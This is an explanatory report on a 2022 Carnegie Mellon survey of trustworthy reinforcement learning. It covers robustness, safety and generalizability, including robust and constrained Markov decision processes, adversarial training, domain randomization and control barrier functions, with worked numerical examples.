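# The CMU Safe AI Lab's survey of trustworthy reinforcement learning: robustness, safety and generalizability

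## What the survey is and the model it builds on

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots, traffic, manufacturing and healthcare. Those who work on trustworthy RL study whether such a program will still behave well outside the setting where it learned, and how to show this beforehand. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is a broad 36-page survey of the field that sorts its problems under robustness, safety and generalizability.

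The seven authors posted the survey on the preprint server arXiv on 16 September 2022. Its pages carry the line "Manuscript submitted to ACM" (the Association for Computing Machinery), but that line comes with ACM's document template and names no journal. No journal version seems to have followed. In July 2025, the arXiv record still had only the first version and no journal reference. In early 2026, Xu still listed the paper as a preprint under review on her homepage, *Mengdi Xu*. The survey therefore describes the literature as of summer 2022.

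Six of the survey's seven authors were at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), where Ding Zhao directs the CMU Safe AI Lab. The seventh, Bo Li, was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. According to a statement at the end of the paper, Mengdi Xu wrote most of the part on robustness, Zuxin Liu most of the part on safety, and Peide Huang most of the part on generalizability. Wenhao Ding contributed to the part on generalizability and Zhepeng Cen to the part on safety. Li and Zhao led the formal framing, guided the students, wrote the introduction, the conclusion and some of the outlook, and revised the whole paper.

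### The Markov decision process

Xu and colleagues' example of a self-driving car illustrates the basics of RL. The agent is the driving software. The environment is everything the software acts on or reacts to, including the road, the other traffic and the car's own mechanics. At each time step, the agent receives the current state of the environment and picks an action, such as braking or steering left. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A designer might give one point for every second of progress along the route and subtract a hundred for a collision.

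The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts to increase the total reward.

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Xu and colleagues write it as a list of six items:

$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, R, P, \rho_0, \gamma)$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the state space, the set of all situations that can arise. For the car, a state would include its position and speed and those of everything nearby.
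- $\mathcal{A}$ is the action space, the set of everything the agent can do.
- $R$ is the reward function. It assigns a number $R(s,a)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $P$ is the transition function, which researchers also call the dynamics. For each state and action it gives the probabilities of the possible next states. Hard braking on a dry road almost always leads to a quick stop, while on ice the same action has a wider and worse spread of outcomes.
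- $\rho_0$ is the probability distribution over starting states: where the car is when the trip begins.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

A policy, written $\pi$, maps each state to a probability distribution over actions, so an agent's choices may be partly random. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. If the car earns one point at each of three steps and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. Discounting also shrinks future penalties, so a 100-point penalty for a collision ten steps from now counts as about 35 points today.

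RL usually aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own choices. A policy with a high average can still fail badly on rare occasions. If one policy earns 10 points on every trip, and another earns 11 points on 99 trips out of 100 but crashes on the other and loses 50, the second averages 10.39 points, so a standard RL algorithm would select it.

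That is one reason a plain MDP is a poor basis for judging whether a policy can be trusted. An MDP also makes the Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the present state and action. It has a single $P$ and a single $R$, so it doesn't account for changes between the simulator and the real world. The policy also receives the true state, which assumes that sensors never fail. Xu and colleagues address these gaps by extending the MDP in each part of the survey, adding a set of possible disturbances for robustness, a separate measure of cost for safety, and a variable that indexes different environments for generalizability.

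The survey's notation changes with the writer. The starting distribution is $\rho_0$ in the part on robustness but often $\mu_0$ in the part on safety. More confusingly, CMDP stands for constrained MDP in Liu's part and contextual MDP in Huang's. These are different models, so the sections below use their full names.

### Four elements, two stages

Xu and colleagues organize the survey around four parts of an RL system that can fail separately: observations, actions, dynamics and rewards.

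Observations fail when the agent perceives the state of the world incorrectly. An attacker might tamper with the input from the car's camera or its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and dirt on the lens could do similar damage. The six items of the MDP don't include observations, so Xu and colleagues add a symbol, $\tilde{s}$, for what the agent sees when it differs from the true state $s$. Actions fail when the machine doesn't do what the software orders, because someone has taken control of the actuators or because a motor is weak or broken. The dynamics fail when the environment responds differently from the one in which the agent learned, as when a simulator had the friction of the road wrong. Rewards fail when the training signal is false, so the agent learns behavior that nobody intended.

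Any of this can happen during training or deployment, which gives eight combinations of unequal importance. Falsifying the reward during training can permanently ruin the car's policy, but it has no effect after deployment, when the policy is frozen and the software no longer uses the reward. Tampering with actuators is nearly the reverse case, and the survey's example is an attacker who manipulates them while a benign policy is running. Xu and colleagues also want researchers to study the links between the stages, since damage done in training may not appear until deployment.

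The three pillars cut across this grid. In the survey's terms, one sentence each will do for now:

- Robustness is the ability of a policy to keep its worst-case performance high under uncertainty or attack.
- Safety is the ability to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying stated limits on harm.
- Generalizability is the ability of a policy to transfer or adapt to a variety of environments, without fitting itself too closely to the ones in which it trained.

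For the car, robustness covers the tampered camera and the hijacked actuator. Safety means avoiding dangerous outcomes on the road and crashes during training, when the agent has to try things to learn. Generalizability means driving properly in another city or season. An engineer can impose a safety limit on training or deployment alone, but generalizability by definition involves both, because it concerns how the agent's training environments relate to those it meets in deployment.

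Xu and colleagues say that a real agent usually needs robustness, safety and generalizability at once, and that the three are strongly connected. Suppose a self-driving car trained on dry roads encounters snow for the first time. One could describe the change in friction as a disturbance the policy should withstand, or the snowy city as a new environment to which it should transfer. If the car slides into a cyclist, that is a safety failure under either description. The one-sentence definitions do not settle how to classify such a case. Later sections consider whether the formal definitions do better.

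The grid also supports the boldest claim in the survey's introduction, that the problems of trust in RL are "orders of magnitude more complicated" than those in traditional machine learning. Xu and colleagues argue that an RL agent has more parts that can go wrong. Researchers have studied faulty inputs to image classifiers at length, but an RL agent's observations, dynamics, actions and rewards can all go wrong, and the parts that involve interaction have received less attention. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but the survey offers no measure of complication, and a count of four elements and two stages does not by itself establish a difference of orders of magnitude.

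A better argument for the claim is that an RL agent's actions affect what it sees next. A classifier that mislabels one photograph gets the same next photograph anyway, but a car that misjudges its lane steers wrongly, and its next camera image comes from a position it should never have been in, perhaps one it never met in training. Errors can therefore build on each other, which makes RL harder to vouch for, though how much harder depends on the task and on how easily the agent can recover.

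### Intrinsic and extrinsic vulnerabilities

The survey focuses on the "intrinsic vulnerabilities" named in its title, which are weaknesses in the agent, its environment, its reward or its cost. Extrinsic vulnerabilities concern the relationship between the agent and people. Xu and colleagues include explainability, privacy, ethics, fairness and human trust among these, and discuss them only briefly, in their outlook.

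The survey limits its scope by assuming, in its introduction, that human preferences and the setting of the agent and environment are "pre-defined". For a self-driving car, this means somebody has already decided what the car is for, what body and sensors it has and where it will drive. The remaining question is whether the policy works reliably.

Some cases are easy to classify. An attacker who corrupts the lidar exploits an intrinsic vulnerability. Training data that reveal the habits of individual drivers are an extrinsic problem, and so is a car that brakes for reasons no passenger can work out. Rewards are harder to classify. If an attacker falsifies the reward during training, the problem is intrinsic, because there was a correct reward to falsify. But if the designers wrote down the wrong reward, nothing in the system has been corrupted, and the assumption puts the mistake outside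 the analysis. This exclusion matters, and the section on open questions returns to it.

Xu and colleagues restrict the survey to the MDP setting to keep its scope manageable for readers. An MDP has a symbol for the reward but none for the person whose wishes the reward is supposed to express, so a survey that stays within this setting will have trouble even stating most extrinsic problems. The assumption also excludes the hardware. Xu and colleagues call their subject "digital" trustworthiness, as distinct from "physical" trustworthiness, which would involve designing the robot's body together with its policy, and "societal" trustworthiness, which concerns people.

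The survey's subject is therefore narrower than trustworthiness as first introduced. Citing the European Commission's expert group on AI, the survey describes trustworthiness as maximizing the benefits of AI systems while minimizing their risks, and acknowledges that a full framework would include many principles and requirements. Zhao's own aim is also broader than the survey. The CMU Robotics Institute describes it as AI that is "robust, safe, generalizable as well as explainable, verifiable, and human-centric". The survey covers the first three qualities, while "explainable" and "human-centric" belong to the part of trustworthiness it leaves out.

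### The earlier surveys

Xu and colleagues justify a new survey by pointing out that existing ones mainly covered limited parts of the subject. They name five, three of them on safety. The oldest of these is by Javier García and Fernando Fernández, from 2015. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), García and Fernández divided the methods into those that change what the agent optimizes, for instance by adding a constraint or a penalty for risk, and those that change how it explores, for instance by giving it outside knowledge. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), covered the methods, theory and applications of safe RL a few months before Xu and colleagues posted their own paper. Lukas Brunke and colleagues reviewed safe learning in robotics the same year, drawing partly on control theory. Moos and colleagues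 surveyed robustness in 2022, and Kirk and colleagues surveyed generalization in 2021.

The claim is fair as a description of those five works, and specialized surveys continued to appear after 2022. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, which appeared almost three years later, also covers only safety, and extends it to settings with several agents.

Xu and colleagues also build on the surveys they set out to join. Their account of generalizability is based on the contextual MDP, which comes from earlier work by Hallak and colleagues and which Kirk and colleagues had already used in their survey.

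It is harder to say how far the new survey unifies robustness, safety and generalizability. It starts each subject from an MDP and then covers terminology, vulnerabilities, methods and benchmarks in the same order, so readers can compare the three in a way the earlier surveys did not allow. But it formalizes them as three separate extensions of the MDP, with no single objective that combines them. In the outlook, Xu and colleagues offer "several hypotheses and thoughts" on how the three relate and remark that researchers have rarely studied the question.

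## Robustness and generalizability: when the world differs from training

A driving policy trained in a simulator will encounter friction, traffic and sensors that differ slightly from the simulated ones. Xu and colleagues cover this mismatch under both robustness and generalizability. The main difference is that robustness measures a policy's worst performance across the conditions it might face, while generalizability usually measures its average performance.

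### The worst-case objective

In robust RL, some part of the MDP is uncertain. Xu and colleagues call it $U$, which may stand for the observed state, the action, the reward function or the transition function. The values that $U$ might take form the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. A robust policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{U \in \mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi, U)$$

where $J(\pi, U)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under a particular $U$. The score of a policy is its return under the most damaging $U$ in the set, and the robust policy has the highest such score. Researchers often picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks $U$. There may be a real attacker, but many methods use an imaginary one to imitate natural trouble such as sensor noise.

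What the adversary controls depends on $U$:

- Observations: the agent acts on $\tilde{s} = s + \epsilon$ instead of the true state $s$. Most work limits the size of $\epsilon$, for instance by capping the change to each pixel of a camera image.
- Actions: Chen Tessler and colleagues studied an adversary who takes over the controls now and then, and one who disturbs every action a little.
- Transitions and rewards: the adversary picks the whole model of the environment, including the friction of the road and the habits of other drivers. This version is the robust MDP.

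A robust MDP assigns no probabilities to the models in its uncertainty set. In a distributionally robust MDP, the model is sampled from a probability distribution that the adversary chooses from an ambiguity set. Xu and colleagues sometimes use "ambiguity set" for both kinds of set. This report uses "uncertainty set" for a set of models and "ambiguity set" for a set of distributions over models.

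Suppose policy A returns 100 on a dry road and 20 on ice, while the more careful policy B returns 70 and 60. Under a robust MDP that includes both conditions, the best choice is B, however rare ice is, because its worst result is 60 and A's is 20. If the engineer knows that 10% of trips are icy, A averages 92 and B averages 69, so A is better. Suppose instead the engineer knows only that the chance of ice is at most $p$. Both policies do worse on ice, so the worst case is a chance of exactly $p$, where A scores $100 - 80p$ and B scores $70 - 10p$. The distributionally robust choice is therefore A when $p$ is below $3/7$, or about 43%, and B when it is above.

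Xu and colleagues conclude that distributional information can make policies less conservative. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), shows that the effect depends on how nature draws the model. If nature draws a fresh model at every time step, independently for each state, only the average model matters. Under mild conditions, the problem is then equivalent to an ordinary robust MDP over the possible averages, and any gain comes from having a smaller set. If nature draws the model once and keeps it, finding the best policy is intractable in general, even with two models and known probabilities. A road that stays icy for a whole trip is an example of this harder case, and the example above is easy only because it has two policies to compare.

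### Hard sets and rectangular sets

Solving the max-min problem for an arbitrary set is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard.

The proof starts from a map of $n$ towns joined by one-way roads. Deciding whether some tour visits every town once and returns home is known to be NP-hard. Each town becomes a state, and the agent earns one point whenever it is at home and nothing elsewhere. The agent has no choices. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must sum to one, and so must those of the roads out.

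To keep the return low, the adversary must keep the agent away from home. Under the rule, the average time between visits home is at most $n$ steps, so the return cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. With four towns and a discount factor of 0.9, this lower bound is about 2.91. The adversary can reach it only if the agent comes home after exactly $n$ steps every time, which requires a full tour. So anyone who can compute the worst-case return can tell whether the map has a tour.

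The rule about roads into a town causes the difficulty, because it ties the adversary's choices in one state to its choices in others. A rectangular set has no such ties. In the strictest kind, the $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for every pair of state and action. One can then compute the value of each state, meaning the best worst-case return from there on, by repeating a local calculation:

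$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. $s$-rectangularity is a looser condition that allows the transitions for different actions in the same state to depend on each other. The best policy may then have to randomize.

Rectangular sets are less realistic because they ignore ties between states. If a drone flies to a house and back in a steady wind, a headwind one way is a tailwind the other way. A rectangular adversary can give it a headwind in both directions, so the policy is optimized for weather that cannot occur. Xu and colleagues list two kinds of set that keep some of these ties. In one, the $r$-rectangular set, all transitions are mixtures of a few shared factors. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a policy on such a set can be NP-hard, even with a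 single factor, if the reward depends on the next state. It becomes tractable when the reward depends only on the current state and action, as in the survey's robust MDP.

### Generalizing across contexts

For generalizability, Xu and colleagues use the contextual MDP, a family of MDPs indexed by a context $z$, such as road friction, lighting or the destination. The environment usually draws $z$ at the start of an episode, and $z$ can affect the starting state, the transitions, the reward or what the agent observes.

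The objective has two stages. Write $G(\pi, z)$ for the performance of policy $\pi$ in context $z$. The agent first trains for $N_{\text{train}}$ steps on contexts from a distribution $\rho_{\text{train}}$:

$$\pi_{\text{train}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \rho_{\text{train}}}\big[G_{\text{train}}(\pi, z)\big]$$

The agent then starts from $\pi_{\text{train}}$ in contexts from $\rho_{\text{test}}$ and aims to maximize the average of $G_{\text{test}}$ after $N_{\text{test}}$ further steps. "Test" here means the target environment, where the agent may keep learning. In the zero-shot case, the trained policy has to work there without further learning.

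Xu and colleagues sort the literature by how the test contexts relate to the training contexts and by which part of the MDP the context changes. The test distribution may be identical to the training distribution, different but fixed, or changing over time. Even the identical case is not trivial, because the agent trains on a limited sample of contexts. A different distribution can also arise from new combinations of familiar conditions, such as when a car trained on dry days, dry nights and snowy days has to drive on a snowy night.

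Counting the entries in their table gives the following picture. Some methods appear in several cells.

| What the context changes | Same distribution | Different distribution | Changing distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Starting state | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dynamics | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Reward | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The dynamics row has 27 of the 45 entries. Xu and colleagues suggest this reflects the popularity of sim-to-real transfer, where an agent trains in a simulator and then runs on a physical machine. The counts describe the tests researchers ran, so a low count in a row does not mean existing methods would fail there.

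### Training against an adversary

Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced RARL, one of the most popular robust methods, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They treated errors in the simulator as extra forces on the robot and trained a second policy, the adversary, to apply those forces. The robot's policy, called the protagonist, learns to earn more reward, and the adversary learns to reduce that reward. The two policies train in turn, each while the other stays fixed. The adversary finds hard cases that random disturbances would seldom produce.

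*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) identifies three weaknesses in this approach. It models the two players as moving at the same time, although engineers fix a policy before deploying it. It rewards the adversary for making the task impossible, and it often makes training unstable. The paper, from Zhao's group, proposes an alternative called RRL-Stack. It is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The protagonist leads, and each update to its policy accounts for how the adversary will react.

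They also changed what the adversary wants. It maximizes

$$\alpha \times (-\text{protagonist's return}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{best possible return})$$

where a third agent, trained in the same environment, supplies an estimate of the best possible return. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the usual worst-case adversary. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the adversary maximizes the protagonist's regret, the gap between what it earned and what it could have earned. Imagine a blocked road where every driver earns 0, and a difficult road where the protagonist earns 20 but a good driver could earn 80. The worst-case adversary chooses the blocked road. The regret adversary chooses the difficult one, from which the protagonist can learn something.

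Huang and colleagues saw this in a simulated highway merge. Within about 20 training iterations, the worst-case adversary had learned to block the main lane, and the protagonist learned only to drive into the end of the ramp. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the protagonist learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane, away from the other car. It also earned much more reward than the baselines when the researchers varied the other car's aggressiveness from 0 to 10.

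Their other test was LunarLander, a simple spacecraft game in which they delayed the agent's actions. RRL-Stack did best, particularly at delays of zero to three steps. They reported no results for delays longer than four steps because every method did badly. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well, but 0.6 already made the agent too cautious. A version that tuned $\alpha$ automatically came close to the best fixed setting, which matters because the range of good values was narrow.

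Each result covers five policies trained from different random seeds, with 48 test episodes per policy. This reasonably supports the change of objective, but only on two simulated tasks with small neural networks. The update also uses second derivatives, which require computation that grows with the square of the number of policy parameters. Huang and colleagues left a more efficient version to future work.

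### Varying, understanding and identifying the environment

Domain randomization trains a single policy across varied simulated conditions, without an adversary. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as mass, friction, control delay, lighting and camera position. Training maximizes the policy's average return across these conditions. Engineers hope the real world will resemble conditions within the simulated range.

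Someone still has to choose the range of randomized settings, but automatic curricula can do part of this work. Ilge Akkaya and colleagues, who trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, widened the ranges only when the policy reached a minimum level of performance. Active Domain Randomization finds the most informative settings by comparing the policy's performance in randomized and reference environments. Xu and colleagues also count adversarial training as a curriculum, since the adversary decides what the agent practices on. All these methods need control over the training environment, which a simulator usually allows.

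System learning, as Xu and colleagues call it, identifies what the environments have in common. Some methods use statistical tests or optimization to estimate a causal graph, a map of which variables influence which. Others identify features that matter in every environment. For example, stopping distance always depends on friction, whatever the color of the car ahead. A third group builds probabilistic models of how environments relate. Mengdi Xu, Zhao and others published one such method in 2020, which keeps a mixture of expert models for environments that change over time.

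With online adaptation, the agent adjusts after deployment. It can estimate physical parameters as it moves and pass them to its policy. It can also use meta-learning, which trains a starting policy that needs only a little new data to fit a new task. Or it can keep several models and use whichever suits the current environment.

A small example from Grand-Clément shows why adaptation can beat a fixed policy even by the worst-case standard. In each round, the agent chooses between two actions without knowing which one leads to a reward. An agent without memory can do no better than flip a coin every round, which earns half the available reward on average. An agent that remembers the first outcome can choose correctly from the second round on.

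The remaining robust methods mostly avoid training a full adversary. Some maximize a provable lower bound on the return, some penalize policies whose actions change sharply when the observation changes slightly, and others solve for the worst model within a fixed distance of the simulator. EPOpt trains a robust policy on an ensemble of simulated models and refines the ensemble with data from the target environment. After training, an agent can choose the action with the highest worst-case value, or try to detect an attack and reconstruct the true observation.

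### Is there a real boundary?

RARL, RRL-Stack and EPOpt all appear under both robustness and generalizability. The formal definitions don't settle which category applies when a car encounters snow, since the change in friction is an uncertain transition function in a robust MDP and a new context in a contextual MDP. When discussing certification, Xu and colleagues suggest that robustness concerns the "worst-case" shift at the level of individual inputs, while generalization concerns a natural shift at the level of distributions.

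This distinction partly holds, because the minimum and the average are different objectives and led to different choices between policies A and B. But the source of the shift does not separate the two subjects, because Xu and colleagues include natural disturbances in robustness from the start. The level at which the shift acts does not separate them either, because they place the distributionally robust MDP, which concerns distributions, under robustness.

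The two objectives are also ends of one scale, conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction $q$ of cases. It equals the ordinary average when $q$ is 100% and approaches the worst case as $q$ shrinks. With a known 10% chance of ice, policy A has a higher value than policy B only when $q$ is above about 23%. Xu and colleagues describe RARL as optimizing this kind of quantity. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) further mixes the vocabularies of robustness and generalization by defining generalization as an average over an ambiguity set.

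The more useful difference is that the contextual MDP separates training from testing and allows learning in between, whereas the max-min objective has one set and one policy and guarantees nothing outside that set. A new destination is therefore a natural generalization problem, since the car must be told where to go or find out. An attacker who studies the finished policy fits robustness better, because no fixed distribution describes what the attacker will do. Changes in dynamics, which make up most of the table, fall between these two cases.

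The table is not always reliable about whether training and test distributions match. It lists them as identical for RRL-Stack, but in LunarLander the adversary could change the delay at every training step, while the delay stayed constant throughout each test episode.

### What has happened to the open problems

Four of the survey's ten takeaways concern robustness and generalizability. One is that nobody has clear principles for choosing an ambiguity set. The range of options is better now. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds the set by mixing several plausible models, so the policy becomes more cautious only as the models disagree more. This is easier to interpret than a ball of arbitrary radius around one model, though someone still has to choose the models.

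Another way to choose an uncertainty set is by its statistical coverage. Grand-Clément notes that if a set built from data contains the true model with 95% probability, the robust policy will achieve its calculated worst-case return with at least that probability. But coverage alone can't determine which set to use, because many sets meet such a standard and some are much more pessimistic than others. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026), which is not about RL, illustrates this with three sets that each cover 85% of outcomes. The one shaped to avoid the directions that increase loss the most has a lower worst-case loss than the others.

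Xu and colleagues also warned that adversaries make policies over-cautious and training unstable, and both problems persist. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) used entropy regularization, a standard way of keeping policies partly random, to try to make the game easier to solve. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still cited instability, even in simple linear problems, as a reason for another variant. Domain randomization has no adversary but can also make a robot too cautious, according to *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025). One policy has to suit every simulator, including those that differ greatly from the real robot.

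Researchers have made more progress on the missing theory of generalization. Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues had already bounded the loss from uniform domain randomization, which draws all settings in the range with equal probability. For $M$ clearly distinct simulators and episodes of $H$ steps, the bound grows as $M^3 \log(MH)$, so doubling the number of simulators multiplies it by more than eight. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) studied a method that first fits the distribution of settings to recorded real-world data. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, they proved that the fitted distribution converges to the true settings as the data grow.

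Their proof assumes that one simulator in the family matches reality exactly and that the data can identify it. In the limit, the fitted distribution has no spread, so the result supports careful measurement of the real system at least as much as it supports randomization. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) also points out that the known bounds on the sim-to-real gap assume a finite set of actions, while most robots choose from a continuous range.

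The last of the four takeaways called for better simulators and more online adaptation to close the sim-to-real gap. Practice has advanced a good deal since then. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that walk over difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions at racing, all with policies trained in simulation. Engineers typically measure the real machine, adjust the simulator to match, and randomize what remains uncertain. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) applies this approach to robot hands. Materials that bend and contact between objects are still hard to simulate, as they were in 2022.

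Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's returns in the two. They argue that the performance gap matters more, since a policy can work well despite an inaccurate simulator. That is sensible, but a small performance gap doesn't show that a policy works, because a robot that fails equally in simulation and in the world has a gap of zero. Fickinger and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the policy's real-world return with the best return possible there.

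A policy with a good return can still be unsafe. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which domain randomization selects a policy that breaks a safety limit in the real world, even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. The action that earns the most reward stays within the limit in simulation but slightly exceeds it in reality.

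## Safety: earning reward within a limit on harm

If a designer subtracts 100 points from the reward for each collision, an agent that makes enough progress can crash sometimes and still earn a high reward. Most work on safe RL therefore records harm separately from the reward and sets a limit on that harm.

### The constrained MDP

The standard model is the constrained MDP, which adds one or more cost functions to the six items of an MDP. A cost function gives each step a number of zero or more, for instance 1 for every step on which a car exceeds the speed limit. With a single cost and a threshold $\kappa$, the problem is

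$$\max_{\pi}\ V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \kappa$$

where $V_r$ is the expected return and $V_c$ is the expected total cost of an episode.

Xu and colleagues distinguish a trajectory-wise limit, which applies to the total cost of an episode, from a state-wise limit, which applies to the cost of each step. If each step of speeding has a cost of 1, a car with a trajectory-wise limit of 10 may speed for ten steps per trip, while a car with a state-wise limit of 0 may never speed. The name "trajectory-wise" is a little misleading, because the formula limits the average over trajectories and a single trip can exceed it.

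The survey also distinguishes safe deployment, where only the finished policy has to meet the limit, from safe exploration, where every policy the agent tries during training has to meet it as well. By default, the survey assumes safe deployment with a trajectory-wise limit, which is the weakest of the four combinations and the one with the most literature.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues in Zhao's group (2022), defines three terms for policies in such a problem. A feasible policy meets the limit. An optimal policy is a feasible policy that earns at least as much reward as any other. A tempting policy earns more reward than the optimal policy.

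Every tempting policy is unsafe, because a policy that met the limit could not earn more than the best feasible policy. When a problem has no tempting policies, an engineer who cares only about deployment can ignore the cost and maximize reward. Whether tempting policies exist depends on the threshold $\kappa$, since a high enough threshold makes every policy feasible.

### Putting a price on harm

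The most common way to solve a constrained MDP is the Lagrangian method. It charges the agent a price $\lambda$, called the multiplier, for each unit of cost above the limit and credits it at the same rate for each unit below:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(\kappa - V_c(\pi)\big)$$

Suppose a car can choose among three policies and the cost limit is 10.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1.5$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
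|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50 | 0 | $50 + 10\lambda$ | 55 | 65 | 80 |
| Moderate | 70 | 10 | $70$ | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast | 100 | 40 | $100 - 30\lambda$ | 85 | 55 | 10 |

The fast policy scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1, the slow policy when $\lambda$ is above 2, and the moderate policy, which is the optimal one, only in between. Early researchers set $\lambda$ by hand, which is hard because the right range depends on the scale of the rewards. Later methods adjust it during training, raising it when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. If $\lambda$ started at 0.5, the car would drive fast and incur a cost of 40, and $\lambda$ would rise until it passed 1.

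The multiplier reacts to harm the policy has already caused, so it can overshoot, and training then swings between policies that cause too much harm and policies that are too cautious. Adam Stooke and colleagues reduced these swings by adjusting the multiplier with PID control, a standard technique for keeping machines at a set point.

The limit applies to average cost, so it permits individual trips that far exceed it. Suppose the car picks a policy at random before each trip, driving fast a quarter of the time and slowly otherwise. Its average cost is a quarter of 40, or exactly 10, so this mixed policy is feasible even though every fast trip has a cost of four times the limit. The mixed policy earns 62.5, less than the moderate policy's 70, so a good algorithm would not choose it here. If the moderate policy earned only 60, the mixed policy would be better, and no value of $\lambda$ would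 select the moderate policy.

Even the moderate policy's average cost of 10 could mean a cost of 10 on every trip, or 1,000 on one trip in a hundred and zero on the rest. Limiting the average is tolerable for energy use or motor wear, but it is a poor way to limit collisions, where a rare large harm matters more than the average. One remedy, from Aivar Sootla and colleagues, is to add the remaining cost budget to the state so that the agent can aim to stay within the limit on practically every episode.

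### What the other methods assume

The Lagrangian method works with most RL algorithms but guarantees little until the multiplier converges. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. CPO searches a small neighborhood of the current policy, called a trust region, for the policy that earns the most reward within the limit. In theory, each update improves the return and stays within the limit. The practical algorithm solves a simplified version of the problem, so it meets the limit only approximately.

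Zhao's group proposed an alternative called CVPO in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). CVPO splits each update into two steps. The first step calculates the action probabilities that would earn the most reward within the cost limit and the trust region, ignoring whether a neural network can represent them. This problem is convex, so computers can solve it reliably. The second step trains the network to reproduce those probabilities. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the idea to policies that can work under a range of cost limits.

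CPO and CVPO both rely on learned estimates of future cost. If the estimates are too low, a policy that looks feasible will break the limit. An agent that must stay safe while it learns therefore needs some knowledge in advance, and the methods differ in what they ask for:

- Uncertainty-aware exploration avoids actions whose outcomes the agent cannot predict well. Some versions have proofs, but mostly for small tables of states or for linear dynamics. Others learn a model of the dynamics and plan for its likely errors, which works only if the model's stated uncertainty is honest.
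- Lyapunov methods use a function that falls at every step as the system moves toward a stable resting point. If the agent can show that the function keeps falling, it knows the system will not run away. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues used this to explore safely, assuming that small changes in state or action have limited effects.
- Safety layers check each action before the machine carries it out and replace an unsafe one with the closest safe one. They can enforce state-wise limits, but they need a precise prediction of the next state, which restricts them to fairly simple dynamics.
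- Formal methods start from a specification in temporal logic, such as "always stay two meters from pedestrians and eventually reach the destination". Someone has to write that specification correctly.

Control barrier functions need a longer explanation, because the survey's description of them is loose. Xu and colleagues say they penalize unsafe states or actions "to infinite cost". That fits the barrier functions of optimization, which designers add to a cost to keep a solution out of bad regions and which, according to the *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024), inspired the word "barrier". In control theory the function does something else. As *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out, the aim is to keep a system from ever leaving a safe set. The function $h$ is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside, and the controller may only choose actions for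 which

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$.

Let $h$ be the distance between two cars beyond a minimum gap of 10 meters, and let $\alpha(h)$ be $0.5h$. With 20 meters to spare, the gap can close at up to 10 meters per second. With 2 meters to spare, it can close at up to 1 meter per second, and at the minimum it cannot close at all. The condition rules out actions instead of penalizing them. An older version, the reciprocal barrier function, grows without bound at the edge of the set, which may explain the survey's wording.

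The guarantee depends on a model of how actions change $h$ and on knowing the current state. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) is one attempt to make the method work when the state is uncertain.

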